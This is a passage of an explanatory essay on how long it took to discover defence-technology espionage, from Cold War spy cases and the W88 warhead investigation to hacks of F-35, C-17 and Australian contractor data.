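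The 1985 paper has better evidence, because the Pentagon could draw on the Soviets' own assessments of what they had stolen. It lists documents on the fire-control radars that pilots of the American F-14, F-15 and F-18 fighters use to find and aim at targets. The F-18 material became the technical basis for radars that let the newest Soviet fighters find and attack aircraft flying below them. Soviet officials estimated that the material had saved them five years and 35 million roubles. The Pentagon noted that managers had a reason to exaggerate such savings, but it considered the overall estimates conservative.

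The F-18 dates from the mid-1970s. If the Americans learned of this theft from Vetrov, they took at most about six years to discover it, roughly half as long as they took to discover the programme.

Much of the collection would have looked harmless to a guard. The Soviets acquired about 100,000 technical documents a year, about 90% of them unclassified. They obtained many American designs abroad, from subsidiaries and foreign firms that helped build American weapons, where Washington had to rely on the host country's police and security service. Someone in Moscow with the complete list could see the overall pattern much more easily than a security officer at any one company.

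### William Bell and a source in Warsaw

William Holden Bell, a radar engineer at Hughes Aircraft in California, was short of money when he became friends with his neighbour Marian Zacharski. Zacharski worked for Polamco, a machinery company owned by the Polish government, and also for Polish intelligence. Over three years he paid Bell about $110,000 for film copies of more than 20 secret reports. The CIA's list of the systems they covered, reprinted by the Congressional Research Service, includes the F-15's radar, a hard-to-detect radar for the B-1 and stealth bombers, and the Phoenix and Patriot missiles.

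The warning came from Jerzy Koryciński, a Polish intelligence officer secretly working for the CIA. According to an extract on CrimeReads from *From Warsaw with Love*, John Pomfret's history of Polish and American espionage, the FBI had hardly any evidence after 250 days of surveillance, while Bell and Zacharski had been carrying secret papers to Europe. Agents questioned Bell anyway on 23 June 1981. They showed him an article about a Polish diplomat who had defected and let him think the diplomat had talked about him. Bell confessed the same day. The FBI arrested Zacharski a few days later, and a court sentenced him to life in prison and Bell to eight years, according to The Washington Post's *Polish Spy Sentenced To Life Term in Prison* (1981).

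The Pentagon dates Bell's spying from 1978, so he confessed between two and a half and three and a half years after he began. The surveillance must have begun by mid-October 1980, so suspicion preceded confirmation by at least eight months.

Koryciński also helped expose James Harper, a Silicon Valley engineer who sold Poland documents on American missile defences. Harper got them through his girlfriend, later his wife, who worked for a defence contractor. From the mid-1970s Koryciński served in the same Warsaw unit as Harper's handler, according to The Brush Pass's *On the Mystery of "Caribou," the CIA's Secret Agent in Polish Intelligence*.

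But Koryciński identified the seller of the missile secrets to the CIA only as "an American businessman," Time's *The FBI cracks a case of missile secrets* reported. Harper then approached the agency anonymously, through a lawyer, to ask for immunity. His answers matched Koryciński's account, and the FBI used clues from both men to identify him. The Pentagon dates the operation from 1971 to 1981, so it had been running for years when Koryciński joined the unit, and it continued for several more.

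Some spies in Western defence operated for even longer. Manfred Rotsch, head of planning at the West German aircraft maker MBB, worked for the KGB from 1967 to 1984 and passed on information about the Tornado combat aircraft. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer, spied for the GRU from 1964 to 1983 and gave it information on anti-aircraft missiles.

### Names from the Mitrokhin archive

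The longest delays ended with Vasili Mitrokhin, an archivist in the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate who spent about 12 years secretly copying from its files by hand. He retired in 1984 and kept the notes hidden until the Soviet Union had collapsed. In 1992 he offered them to the British at an embassy in the Baltic states, reportedly after the Americans had turned him away.

Mitrokhin's notes described a British aeronautical engineer, code-named ACE, whom the KGB recruited in 1967. ACE gave the KGB about 90,000 pages on aircraft and engines, including the supersonic airliner Concorde. If the British first learned of this from Mitrokhin, they discovered it about 25 years after the KGB recruited ACE.

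Another entry concerned Melita Norwood, a secretary at a British metals research association that worked for the atomic bomb project. The KGB had recruited her in 1937, and she gave it papers on the project in 1945. Britain's security service suspected her by 1965, within 20 years of that theft, but decided not to question her. Confirmation came about 47 years after the theft. Newspapers named Norwood in September 1999, when she was 87, and the government did not prosecute her.

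### Adolf Tolkachev, who stole from the Soviets

The Soviet Union also lost aircraft designs and was slow to find out. In January 1977, Adolf Tolkachev, a radar designer at a Moscow research institute, approached the CIA's Moscow chief at a petrol station and dropped a note into his car. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) uses the agency's files to describe what happened next.

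CIA headquarters refused to answer Tolkachev's first approach. The KGB often sent out false volunteers to identify American officers, and Tolkachev had given neither his name nor any sign of what he knew. He tried three more times by May. In December he handed over two typed pages on the electronics of a Soviet aircraft, and headquarters again refused. It relented after the Pentagon asked for this kind of information and Tolkachev delivered more. A CIA officer first spoke to him by telephone on 5 March 1978, and they met on 1 January 1979.

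Tolkachev brought 91 pages of notes to that meeting, with formulas, diagrams and specifications for weapons that were not yet fully in service. American military officials said in May 1979 that his information had saved them up to five years of research and development, the same saving the Soviets claimed from the F-18 documents.

Soviet security had some chances to catch him. He lived about 400 metres from the American embassy and shared an open office with 24 colleagues. In 1978 he posted three harmless-looking letters with reports in invisible writing on the back. All three arrived with signs that someone, presumably the Soviet authorities, had opened them, but no one had noticed the writing. In 1983 his institute investigated a suspected leak about an aircraft's target-recognition system but did not identify him.

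The KGB arrested Tolkachev in June 1985 and executed him the next year. News reports at the time blamed Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA officer. Aldrich Ames, who still worked for the CIA, also gave the KGB Tolkachev's name, though probably too late to make a difference. The Soviet Union took up to seven and a half years from the two typed pages to confirm the theft, and it too learned from informants on the other side.

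### Whether a state can pay for earlier warning

| Case | First loss | Confirmation | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nunn May, research in Canada | 1945 | September 1945 | months |
| Bell, radar and missile reports | 1978 | June 1981 | 2½ to 3½ years |
| Tolkachev, Soviet aircraft electronics | December 1977 | by June 1985 | up to 7½ years |
| Directorate T's programme as a whole | 1970 | summer 1981 | about 11 years |
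| ACE, aircraft and engines | 1967 or later | 1992 | up to 25 years |
| Norwood, papers on the bomb project | 1945 | 1992 | about 47 years |

In every row of the table, the victim found out because someone who worked, or had worked, for the thief's side chose to talk. The same was true of Oscar Seborer, and a walk-in later brought the Americans a revealing document about their W88 warhead. Gouzenko talked because he did not want to go home and Vetrov because he had become disillusioned with Soviet life, while Mitrokhin waited until the Soviet Union collapsed. Tighter security at Hughes might have stopped Bell from taking the reports, but once he had taken them, the company's security had very little effect on when the United States found out.

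A government can choose to spend money and effort on detecting theft by recruiting people inside a rival's intelligence service, so the timing of these discoveries was not all luck. Koryciński is the best example. The FBI noticed him in Chicago in the early 1970s, when he was working under diplomatic cover at the Polish consulate, and American intelligence eventually recruited him. He was in place before Bell sold his first report. Besides the Bell and Harper cases, he provided leads in at least a handful of other major ones, a former FBI counterintelligence official told The Brush Pass. John Palevich, the CIA officer who handled him, said of Zacharski: "If we hadn't had a source, he would've gotten away with everything."

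If the CIA had heeded the warnings of the 1970s and made Soviet technology theft a priority in 1973, it might have found someone like Vetrov years earlier. Casey began giving the subject priority in 1981 by assigning it to a committee on critical gaps in collection. Governments also lose time by turning volunteers away. Tolkachev waited 14 months for a telephone call from the CIA. The agency's caution was reasonable, because it could have lost officers in Moscow to a false volunteer.

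The argument is partly persuasive, but money cannot guarantee a source in the right office. Koryciński could help expose Bell only because Bell had been recruited by Polish intelligence. If the GRU had recruited Bell first, Koryciński would probably never have heard of him.

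## Clues in the thief's own weapons: the W88 warhead

A victim with no source on the other side can still look for signs of theft in what the other side builds. On 3 August 1947, three bombers that looked just like the American B-29 flew over an air show near Moscow. Western observers could explain them as the three B-29s that had landed in the Soviet Far East in 1944 after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union, then neutral in the war with Japan, had kept those planes. Then a fourth aircraft of the same family appeared, in most accounts a passenger version, and the observers realized that Soviet factories had built a copy of the B-29, the Tupolev Tu-4.

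The Americans had known for three years that they had lost the aircraft, but not that anyone was copying them. Seeing only three bombers would have been weak evidence of copying, because Soviet crews could have been flying the captured planes. The fourth could not have been one of those. The observers also knew where Soviet engineers could have got the design, and they could see the result in daylight. American analysts had neither advantage when they began to suspect that China had stolen the W88 design.

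### The Chinese tests

The W88 is a small thermonuclear warhead carried by the Trident II missile on American submarines. It fits into a slender cone, so one missile can carry several and deliver them accurately. China's long-range missiles in the early 1990s carried much heavier warheads. These were based on 1950s-era designs, according to the Cox Committee's *Cox Report Overview* (1999), the public summary of a congressional investigation into Chinese acquisition of American technology.

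China conducted a series of nuclear tests between 1992 and 1996. American analysts thought China was trying to develop lighter warheads with more explosive power for their weight. Officials doubted that Chinese science was advanced enough to produce such warheads unaided, so they suspected theft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem* (1999).

The analysts could not inspect China's warheads, so they had to infer the designs from the size of the explosions, the country's missile plans and whatever intelligence they had. In April 1995 a few analysts in the Energy Department's intelligence office, headed by Notra Trulock, wrote a memorandum alleging espionage. In May an enlarged group, which included a weapons designer from Los Alamos, reached the same conclusion. *The Predicate*, a chapter of the Justice Department's review of the government's investigation (*The Bellows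 Report*, 2000), describes these memoranda.

In July Trulock assembled a panel of experts from the CIA, military intelligence and the weapons laboratories, including Los Alamos and its rival Lawrence Livermore. He asked them whether they could rule out espionage as a probable source of China's progress.

### How much a resemblance proves

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives how much a similar weapon should change an investigator's estimate of the odds of theft. The investigator multiplies the initial odds by the probability of the evidence if there was a theft, divided by its probability if there was none.

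The numbers in this section's calculations are illustrative. Suppose the analysts begin with a 20% probability that China stole the design, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose also that China has a 60% chance of producing a similar warhead with the stolen design and a 20% chance without it. Because a similar warhead is three times as likely with the stolen design, its appearance triples the odds of theft to 0.75. The probability of theft is then 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or 43%, which is still less likely than not.

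The ratio is low because any country that wants to put a nuclear weapon on a mobile missile needs a small, light warhead. The Soviet Il-76 transport's likeness to the American C-141 also proved little, because similar requirements can produce similar designs.

Much of the argument in Washington was in effect about the 20% chance that China could have done it alone. The Cox Committee thought this chance was tiny, writing that without stolen secrets China would have found it "virtually impossible" to test small warheads successfully by 1996. This was reasonable, since China had carried out fewer than 50 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000. If the chance was 0.6%, the ratio becomes 100 and the probability of theft rises to 96%.

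Chinese weapons scientists gave a different history to Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos scientist who took part in exchanges with them in the 1990s. They said that China had begun work on small warheads in the 1970s but, for lack of supercomputers, had not succeeded until a test on 25 September 1992. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a survey of the controversy, reports Stillman's account. The scientists had an obvious interest in denying theft, but their story is plausible.

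Trulock's panel included people who had designed and tested dozens of warheads. They concluded that China might have made the advance on its own, although, according to a second-hand account in an October 1995 FBI cable, they considered this possible but not probable. A ratio of 5 or 10 might fairly represent that view and would put the probability of theft at 56% or 71%. Either probability would justify an investigation without confirming a theft.

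### The document

The stronger evidence came in 1995, when a Chinese national approached the CIA outside China and handed over documents. One of them, which the Chinese government had classified "Secret", contained design information on the W88 and technical information on about half a dozen other American warheads. The Congressional Research Service dates that document to 1988.

The panel had the document by its third meeting, on 16 August. According to a note in *The Predicate*, the document brought the experts together, and one person thought they would have reached no consensus without it. On 8 September they set out their conclusions in nine points on two pages, and one member dissented from two of the points. They agreed that China had obtained classified information about the W88, and that this had helped China by showing what was achievable and which dead ends to avoid.

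A document can be much stronger evidence of theft than a resemblance between designs because it can contain the victim's own figures. Two teams may independently choose a similar shape for a part, but they are very unlikely to arrive at the same measurements throughout. The table starts from a 20% probability of theft in each case.

| Evidence (illustrative numbers) | Chance of it if China stole the design | Chance of it if China did not | Ratio | Probability of theft |
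| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A similar warhead | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |
| A similar warhead that China could hardly have built alone | 60% | 0.6% | 100 | 96% |
| A document with the victim's unpublished figures | 50% | 0.1% | 500 | 99% |
| A document with figures that anyone could look up | 50% | 30% | 1.7 | 29% |

The last two rows show how much depends on whether the figures were secret. Outsiders cannot check whether the W88 figures were secret, because censors removed most of the description of the document from the published review. According to the review, the experts did not think the compromised information was public.

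### What a planted document proves

By mid-1996 the CIA had decided that the walk-in was secretly working under the direction of Chinese intelligence. On 29 July it warned the agencies that had received the document, and two days later FBI headquarters told its agents to suspend their investigation. The Energy Department reexamined the evidence and on 19 August told the FBI that it stood by its conclusion, so the FBI resumed the investigation. Only a small group did this review, but no member of the original panel disagreed with the result when the Justice Department's reviewers later interviewed them.

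Nobody has established why China would reveal that it had American secrets. According to the Congressional Research Service, China may have wanted to make its nuclear forces look more formidable, set off a disruptive spy hunt in the United States or build up the walk-in's credibility, or it may have blundered.

The panel was right to keep its conclusion. Chinese intelligence could not have put secret American figures into a document without having them, so the ratio of 500 for whether China had W88 secrets hardly changes if the document was planted. But a planted document is much weaker evidence for claims its author could have invented. Suppose it includes a claim that China has built a working copy. If an honest document would include this claim 80% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 8, and a 20% probability rises to 67%. If a planter would include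 the claim either way, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 20%. With a 50% chance that the document is a plant, the probability rises only to 29%.

What a planted document leaves out calls for the same caution. Chinese intelligence could have withheld material that pointed to its source, or included material that pointed to the wrong laboratory.

The Congressional Research Service also mentions that a rival of China may have planted the papers. In that case, the secret figures in them would still prove that the United States had lost the design, but not that China had taken it. A plant by a rival seems less likely, given the CIA's judgment about who controlled the walk-in.

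The FBI apparently accepted the warning, and so did not try to question the walk-in for further leads before 1999.

### The length of the delay

It is uncertain how long the W88 theft went undiscovered because nobody knows when it took place. In *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*, Spratt, a Democratic congressman who sat on the Cox Committee, puts the theft between 1984 and 1992 and gives the intelligence agencies' best estimate as 1984 to 1988. The narrower range is more convincing because a Chinese document written in 1988 could not contain secrets stolen later. However, if someone planted the document, they could have put a false date on it.

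| From | To | Time elapsed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First loss (1984–1992) | Confirmation (September 1995) | about 3 to 11 years |
| First loss (1984–1988, the likelier range) | Confirmation | about 7 to 11 years |
| Suspicion (1992 at the earliest) | Confirmation | up to 3 years |
| Confirmation | Public disclosure (January 1999) | about 3 years 4 months |
| First loss | Identification | still open in 2006 |

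The tests could have shortened the delay only by leading someone to look for more evidence, and it is unclear whether they did. The first memorandum alleging espionage came nearly three years after the 1992 test that Stillman described. The decisive document then arrived because Chinese intelligence chose to send it. Without it, the experts might still have been arguing about the tests years later.

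### The Cox Committee and its critics

The House of Representatives set up the Cox Committee in 1998 to investigate launches of American satellites on Chinese rockets. Its staff learned about the W88 only in mid-October, and the committee held two hearings on the subject before finishing a classified report at the turn of the year. All nine members, five Republicans and four Democrats, approved it. The public version came out on 25 May 1999.

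The committee found that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including every one then deployed on a ballistic missile. It wrote that the secrets gave China design information "on a par with our own" and expected China to use parts of the stolen designs in its next generation of weapons.

Spratt had voted for the report but thought some of these statements went too far. He said the intelligence agencies were sure that China had design information on only two of the seven warheads, the W88 and the older W70, a version of which was a neutron bomb. For four others, he said, China had obtained classified information that did not amount to a design. He regretted that the committee had not had time to hear senior laboratory figures such as Harold Agnew, who directed Los Alamos when it did the basic test for the W88. In a letter to a newspaper, Agnew argued that having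 another country's computer codes was very different from being able to build its warhead.

A harsher critique came from Stanford University in December 1999. *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999) went through the committee's claims one by one. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had advised several presidents, wrote the chapter on nuclear weapons. He found nothing in the committee's public report that traced any Chinese weapon to a stolen American design. China had tested a warhead that possibly used similar principles to the W88, but experts believed it was larger and not remotely a copy. Panofsky accepted that the walk-in's document, if genuine and based on more than public sources, would show that China had obtained secrets, but not where they had leaked.

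Nicholas Rostow, who had been the committee's deputy staff director, replied that almost all of its important findings rested on classified information. This objection is fair, since Panofsky was judging the published text and his colleagues acknowledged that the supporting facts might be secret. But readers cannot check a claim that relies on secret evidence.

Both sides had reasons to favor their conclusions. The Stanford volume's editor, Michael May, had directed Livermore, one of the laboratories the committee accused of poor security. Norm Dicks, the committee's senior Democrat, called its report a worst-case scenario.

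The Justice Department's reviewers, who had access to the classified record, found support for both sides. The panel of experts agreed with the committee that China had obtained secret information about the W88, but also agreed with Panofsky that China might have developed its new warheads without that information.

U.S. intelligence agencies had taken much the same position in April 1999. Their *Intelligence Community Damage Assessment of China's Acquisition of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Information* concluded that China had obtained classified information by espionage and that this had "probably accelerated" its work on future weapons. China had also used published material, contacts with foreign scientists and its own research, and the agencies could not determine how much each had contributed. They did not know whether China had any blueprints, and they saw no sign that it had modernized its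 deployed nuclear force.

Six outside experts reviewed that assessment, according to the CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999). One was John Foster, another laboratory veteran Spratt wished the committee had heard. A separate presidential panel under the former senator Warren Rudman also endorsed the assessment, rejecting both the view that China had learned very little and the view that it had nearly duplicated the W88. The April assessment, which confirms a theft but leaves its scope open, is probably the best summary of the evidence.

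### The search for the source

The investigators never established who gave China the W88 information. The warhead was in service, so the Navy, contractors and several Energy Department sites held information about it, which made the number of possible sources very large. A scientist explained this to the FBI in September 1996, but the agents on the case did not act on it.

By then investigators were concentrating on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist in the Los Alamos division that designed nuclear weapons. His name and a reference to his wife already appeared in Energy Department notes of 6 June 1995, before the expert panel had met or the department had received the walk-in's document. The department's inquiry ended in May 1996 with a report that named Lee as the only person it had identified with opportunity, motive and legitimate access.

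The Justice Department's reviewers severely criticized this inquiry in *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, another chapter of their report. They thought Lee deserved investigation but found that the Energy Department had improperly dismissed other suspects and locations. They found no evidence of racial bias.

According to *The Predicate*, the FBI also spent years "investigating the wrong crime" because it misunderstood the expert panel's findings. The panel had found a limited compromise, which many people could have caused. But at a briefing on 31 October 1995, with no weapons designer present, the Energy Department's intelligence office gave the FBI a different account and attributed it to the panel. The FBI never received the panel's two pages.

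The delay had also made the search harder. The investigators wanted to compare the people who knew about the W88 with those who had travelled to China. For the years in question, the Energy Department had no central system for recording its staff's foreign travel and had not required anyone to keep such records permanently. If the theft had been discovered in 1986, investigators could have relied on people's memories and whatever papers their offices still had.

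In December 1999 the Justice Department charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information, in a case separate from the W88 theft. He spent nine months in jail without bail and pleaded guilty to one count in September 2000, and the judge apologized to him. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage.

The FBI widened its search in April 1999. By October 2000 it was looking mainly at the Defense Department and its contractors, because the intelligence agencies had concluded that Chinese spies had obtained more secrets about missiles, including heat shields, than about nuclear weapons. If the agencies were right, the investigators had spent their first years looking in the wrong place.

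The W88 evidence concerned the warhead's design, so it was little help in identifying a spy. Decoded Soviet cables had described spies' journeys, jobs and relatives, which the FBI could match to a person. A warhead test provides no such details, and a technical document may not either.

### Why a weapon gives late warning

A victim cannot recognize a stolen design in the thief's weapon until the thief has built it. If China took the W88 information between 1984 and 1988, its 1992 tests came four to eight years later. The first Soviet atomic test came more than four years after Klaus Fuchs passed on the implosion design.

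China took even longer to test a neutron bomb. The Cox Committee reported that China stole W70 design information from Livermore in the late 1970s and that the American government learned of the theft within months. China tested a neutron bomb in 1988, so if the test had been the first clue, discovery would have taken about ten years. The short delay is uncertain because the committee did not reveal how the government found out so quickly, and press accounts collected by the Congressional Research Service date the start of the FBI's investigation to perhaps 1986.

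Some thefts may never show in a weapon. A designer who uses stolen secrets mainly to avoid approaches that don't work can save years of work and still produce a warhead that looks like his own design.

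## Computer intrusions: the F-35, the C-17 and a small contractor

A stolen design can take years to appear in a weapon, but a computer intrusion leaves traces as it happens. Servers keep logs of who connected and when. Network equipment can record how much data went out and where. Intruders leave programs behind on the machines they used, and their last commands may stay in a computer's memory until something overwrites them.

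These traces don't last, because companies delete old logs, intruders wipe others, and restarting a computer clears its memory. The traces help only if someone looks at them in time.

### The F-35 break-ins

On 21 April 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that spies had repeatedly broken into computers holding information about the F-35, a fighter designed to evade radar. Lockheed Martin was developing the plane for the United States and several allies, and at about $300 billion it was the Pentagon's most expensive weapon. The intruders had entered through the networks of two or three contractors, and the break-ins went back at least to 2007, according to Scientific American's summary of the story, *Unknown hackers steal details on U.S. Joint Strike Fighter project*. A senior defence official anonymously confirmed the breach that day and said it had happened nearly two years earlier,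 according to Fox News' *Official*.

The public learned of the theft from the newspaper story, almost two years after the middle of 2007, but officials had known for much of that time. In his book *@War* (2014), excerpted in The World's *A huge intelligence screw-up turned the government and private companies into cyberwarfare*, the journalist Shane Harris dates the first raids to late 2006 and writes that the spies were at work for months before anyone noticed. He does not date the detection, but 2007 seems likely.

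The Air Force, which ran the programme, knew that the data had been stolen before it knew whose computers the thieves had taken it from. The source could have been Lockheed, its main partners Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems, or any of the more than a thousand smaller firms that also worked on the aircraft.

One of the Air Force's investigators, a former military hacker, began at Lockheed, where he met the company's lawyers. He asked them to let him examine the internal networks and a laptop like those the employees used. They gave him a brand-new laptop, so he learned nothing from it. Harris suggests that Lockheed feared what a thorough search would reveal to its customers and shareholders. He does not name the investigator or give the company's side, but the motive is believable because Lockheed held at least $33.5 billion in government contracts in 2006.

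The generals in charge of the F-35 demanded full cooperation. Over the next several months, investigators found that intruders had broken into Lockheed's networks repeatedly, though they could not say exactly how many times, and that subcontractors in several countries were also victims. More than a year later, they were still discovering breaches they had missed. Discovery therefore took months for the first breach and probably more than a year for some others.

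Some officials marvelled at how little care the intruders took to cover their tracks. If they were right, the delay in discovery probably had more to do with how poorly the contractors watched their networks than with the intruders' skill.

The public had a hint of the trouble before the newspaper story. In May 2008 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, obtained a report by the Pentagon's inspector general suggesting that unauthorized access at BAE Systems might have compromised F-35 technology. According to Defense Industry Daily's *Reports of Cyberthefts From F-35 Program*, the inspector general withdrew the report that October for lack of "sufficient appropriate evidence". The withdrawn report is poor evidence of a theft, but it shows that someone in the Pentagon suspected one about a year before the newspaper story.

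### What the F-35 intruders took

Investigators knew roughly how much data had been taken, several terabytes, but much less about what it contained. The intruders had installed software that encrypted the data as they copied it. An investigator who records encrypted traffic can see the size, time and destination of each transfer but can't read the files. American codebreakers overcame a similar problem with the Soviet cables because the KGB had reused pages of its one-time pads, but nobody has reported such a mistake by the F-35 intruders.

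The newspaper's sources thought the most sensitive material, on the flight controls and sensors, was safe because it was stored on computers not connected to the internet. They knew the intruders had got into the system that diagnoses maintenance problems during flight.

Lockheed told Reuters it believed the newspaper was wrong about successful attacks on the F-35. Its chief financial officer, Bruce Tanner, added that "to our knowledge there's never been any classified information breach". As Defense Industry Daily pointed out, Tanner and the newspaper could both be right, because a contractor can lose a great deal of sensitive material without losing anything classified. But Tanner could speak only for what the company knew, and the encryption had kept investigators from learning exactly what was taken.

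Documents leaked later suggest the losses were worse. In January 2015 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published NSA slides from the files of Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency. The slides listed details of the F-35's radar and engine among what Chinese hackers had obtained. This seems to conflict with the claim that the plans for the sensors were safe, but the radar details may have come from another break-in, since the raids that began in 2006 were not the last.

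Accounts also differed on who was responsible. The newspaper's sources traced the intruders with a "high level of certainty" to Chinese internet addresses and to techniques from earlier attacks. The anonymous defence official said it was unclear who had done it. Dorothy Denning of the Naval Postgraduate School told Scientific American that someone else could have hijacked computers in China to put the blame there. Harris, writing five years later, saw little doubt that the intruders were in China.

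### Su Bin's lists

A group that hacked Boeing a few years later left much better records of what it wanted. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who called himself Stephen Su in North America, ran a small aviation company named Lode-Tech. He conspired with two hackers in China from October 2008 to March 2014, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’*. They wanted data on the C-17, a large Boeing military transport, and the F-22 and F-35 fighters, among other things.

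The conspiracy ran until May 2014, according to the Justice Department's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin*, in which Su described the method. He told the hackers which people and companies to target. One of them broke in and emailed Su lists of accessible files. Su, who was trained in aviation, marked the files worth stealing, and the hacker then stole them. Su translated some of the stolen material into Chinese, and all three men wrote reports on its value.

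On 21 January 2010 the hacker sent Su several lists of C-17 files and asked which ones were important. Within a week Su returned a 1,467-page list with 146 files and folders highlighted in yellow. By 2 February he had shown some stolen C-17 files to experts in China, according to the Justice Department's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016). The first theft from Boeing therefore happened no later than 2 February.

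Prosecutors argued that Su's choices saved the hackers from downloading files they didn't need. Smaller downloads would also have been harder to notice. To hide where the data was going, the group sent it through at least three countries, including one on poor terms with the United States, according to SC Magazine's *The long and winding road*.

The size of the theft is uncertain. Segal's *After a Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Hacking* and Kidwell's *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government* both put it at about 630,000 C-17 files. That number seems to come from the hackers, who claimed to have taken 630,000 files, or 65 gigabytes, according to the journalist Jim Sciutto's *The Shadow War* (2019). But prosecutors told the court in 2016 that one hacker had claimed 85,000. The two figures may count different things, and the hackers had reason to exaggerate because they were trying to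 win support for more work. The prosecutors based their estimate of the damage on only seven technical manuals, which they said had cost nearly $1.9 million to produce.

The stolen material was valuable even if the lower number is right. According to Segal, it included detailed drawings, measurements of the wings and fuselage, and flight test data. Kidwell, a historian for the Air Force's investigators, notes that much of the material was not classified, but that as a whole it let China reverse-engineer many of the aircraft's parts.

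### When Boeing and the FBI found out

The court papers give exact dates for the emails about the stolen files, but neither the facts Su admitted in his plea agreement nor the prosecutors' sentencing response gives the date when Boeing or the FBI first learned of the theft.

Sciutto gives the best estimate, writing that the group had free access to Boeing's network for three years before anyone discovered the intrusion. The hackers broke in during January 2010, according to the FBI's complaint as reported by The Register (2014), so the discovery would fall in early 2013. Sciutto does not give a source for the three-year figure, but he interviewed Bob Anderson, a former head of counterintelligence at the FBI who had seen the intelligence on the case.

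In the complaint, an FBI agent wrote that a list of C-17 files in Su's emails from January 2010 closely matched the files and folders on Boeing's computers. Someone must have compared the two before Canadian police arrested Su in the summer of 2014, so that is the latest possible date of discovery. The C-17 theft therefore took between three and four and a half years to discover.

SC Magazine reported that Boeing denied anyone had broken into its network. The denial is hard to believe given the matching list and Su's guilty plea, which names Boeing among the companies whose computers the group had agreed to enter.

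If the discovery came in early 2013, the conspiracy continued for another year or more. The FBI may have been gathering evidence in the meantime. It had to trace the group through computers in several countries, and removing the hackers from Boeing's network would have warned them.

The sentencing response shows when two of the engineers whose work the group stole examined the copies. On 9 July 2014 the FBI showed John Korstian, a Lockheed engineer, a plan for the F-35's flight tests that Su had partly translated by March 2012. Korstian was responsible for the original, which took almost 60,000 hours of work. The copy contained pictures of a test aircraft that did not exist when he finished the plan in August 2001, so the group had stolen a later version.

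Eight days after meeting Korstian, agents showed another engineer, Nicolas DeSimini, images of a training presentation he had written about the F-22's missile launcher. One of the hackers had emailed the images to Su on 4 April 2010, more than four years earlier. The slides named EDO, a company that had since become part of another firm. Agents already had both documents from the emails, so the meetings do not show when the thefts were discovered, but they suggest how long the people who knew the material best may have been unaware of them.

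Even with the emails, investigators could not trace every file to a particular company's computers. Contractors share documents with partners and suppliers, so a file written at Lockheed could have been stolen from any of several networks.

The emails gave investigators evidence of the theft, as the decoded cables had in the atomic spy cases. They were the thieves' own messages and contained dates, lists of files and pictures of the hackers' military identity cards, so the FBI did not have to infer the theft from similarities between American aircraft and China's newer fighters and transports. Su pleaded guilty in March 2016, and a judge sentenced him that July to 46 months in prison.

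Anderson told Sciutto that the FBI's cyber division knew of perhaps 10% or less of intrusions like this one. He was in a good position to estimate, but the figure is still a guess, because nobody can count undetected intrusions.

### A small contractor in Australia

In July 2016 an intruder got into the network of an Australian aerospace engineering firm with about 50 employees. The firm was a subcontractor four levels below the big defence companies, and one person managed all its computers. Mitchell Clarke of the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, described the case at a conference in October 2017, and iTnews published a long account of his talk.

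The intruder got in through a helpdesk server that was open to the internet and running outdated software. He uploaded a small program that let him control the server, then collected the passwords stored on it. Every Windows computer in the firm had an administrator account with the same name and password, so he was soon logging on to almost every server. He also read the chief engineer's email.

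The news site ZDNet, reporting on the same talk, wrote that the intruder got in by mid-July and began copying data about two weeks later. He took about 30 gigabytes, which he compressed into two files disguised as pictures and downloaded over an ordinary web connection. The material covered the F-35, the P-8 submarine-hunting aircraft, a guided bomb and several Australian naval vessels. One ship diagram was detailed enough to show that the captain's chair was a metre from the navigator's.

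Christopher Pyne, the defence industry minister, said the information was commercial and not classified, according to AFP's *F-35 stealth fighter data stolen in Australia defence hack* (2017). Some of it was nevertheless subject to American arms export controls.

The firm had missed at least one clue. The server that controlled everyone's logins crashed nine hours after the intruder stole passwords from it. Windows automatically saved a record of the crash, and investigators later found the output of the intruder's password-stealing tool in it. Someone who knew how to read that record could have discovered the break-in within a day of the password theft, but the firm had a single employee in charge of every computer, who could hardly have been expected to do so.

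The firm instead learned of the breach from an outsider. An organization that Clarke did not name told the Signals Directorate at the start of November. The organization had known about the intrusion since July but had to complete legal and regulatory procedures before it could pass on the warning. Someone had therefore detected the intrusion within weeks at most, and the procedures took up nearly all of the three months that followed. The investigators called this period "Alf's Mystery Happy Fun Time", after their nickname for the hacker.

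Even then the firm was slow to believe the news. When officials arrived at its office, the staff called the government's two cyber security hotlines to check the visitors' identities. The people who answered at both hotlines said that no one was coming and that it was a scam.

The investigators learned the scope of the theft partly by luck. Their informant had told them that eight gigabytes of encrypted data had left through a remote-access server. They found no sign that anyone had misused the service. But the server had been running ever since the theft and had done so little that its memory still held the intruder's compression command, which showed the folder he had copied. If someone had restarted the server in August, the investigators might never have found out. Clarke said that his team often finishes a case without knowing what an intruder took, or whether he took anything. In this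 case, they never worked out which emails he had read.

### Lockheed's claim of quick detection

Lockheed reported a much better result in 2011. In a press release of 28 May, Lockheed Martin (2011) said that its security team had "almost immediately" detected a "significant and tenacious attack" on 21 May, and that no customer, programme or employee data had been compromised.

This is the company's own account. Lockheed does not define "almost immediately" in it, and had the same reasons to reassure customers and shareholders as in 2009. The claim is still plausible, because the F-35 break-ins had given the company a strong reason to watch its networks more closely.

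Even if the claim is entirely true, it covers only one attack, which Lockheed caught. Within a year, Su was translating the F-35 test plan. The hackers may have stolen the plan from another company or at another time, so this does not contradict the press release, but it does show that catching one intruder quickly was not enough to keep Lockheed's work secret.

| Case | First loss | Confirmation | Discovery lag | Public disclosure |
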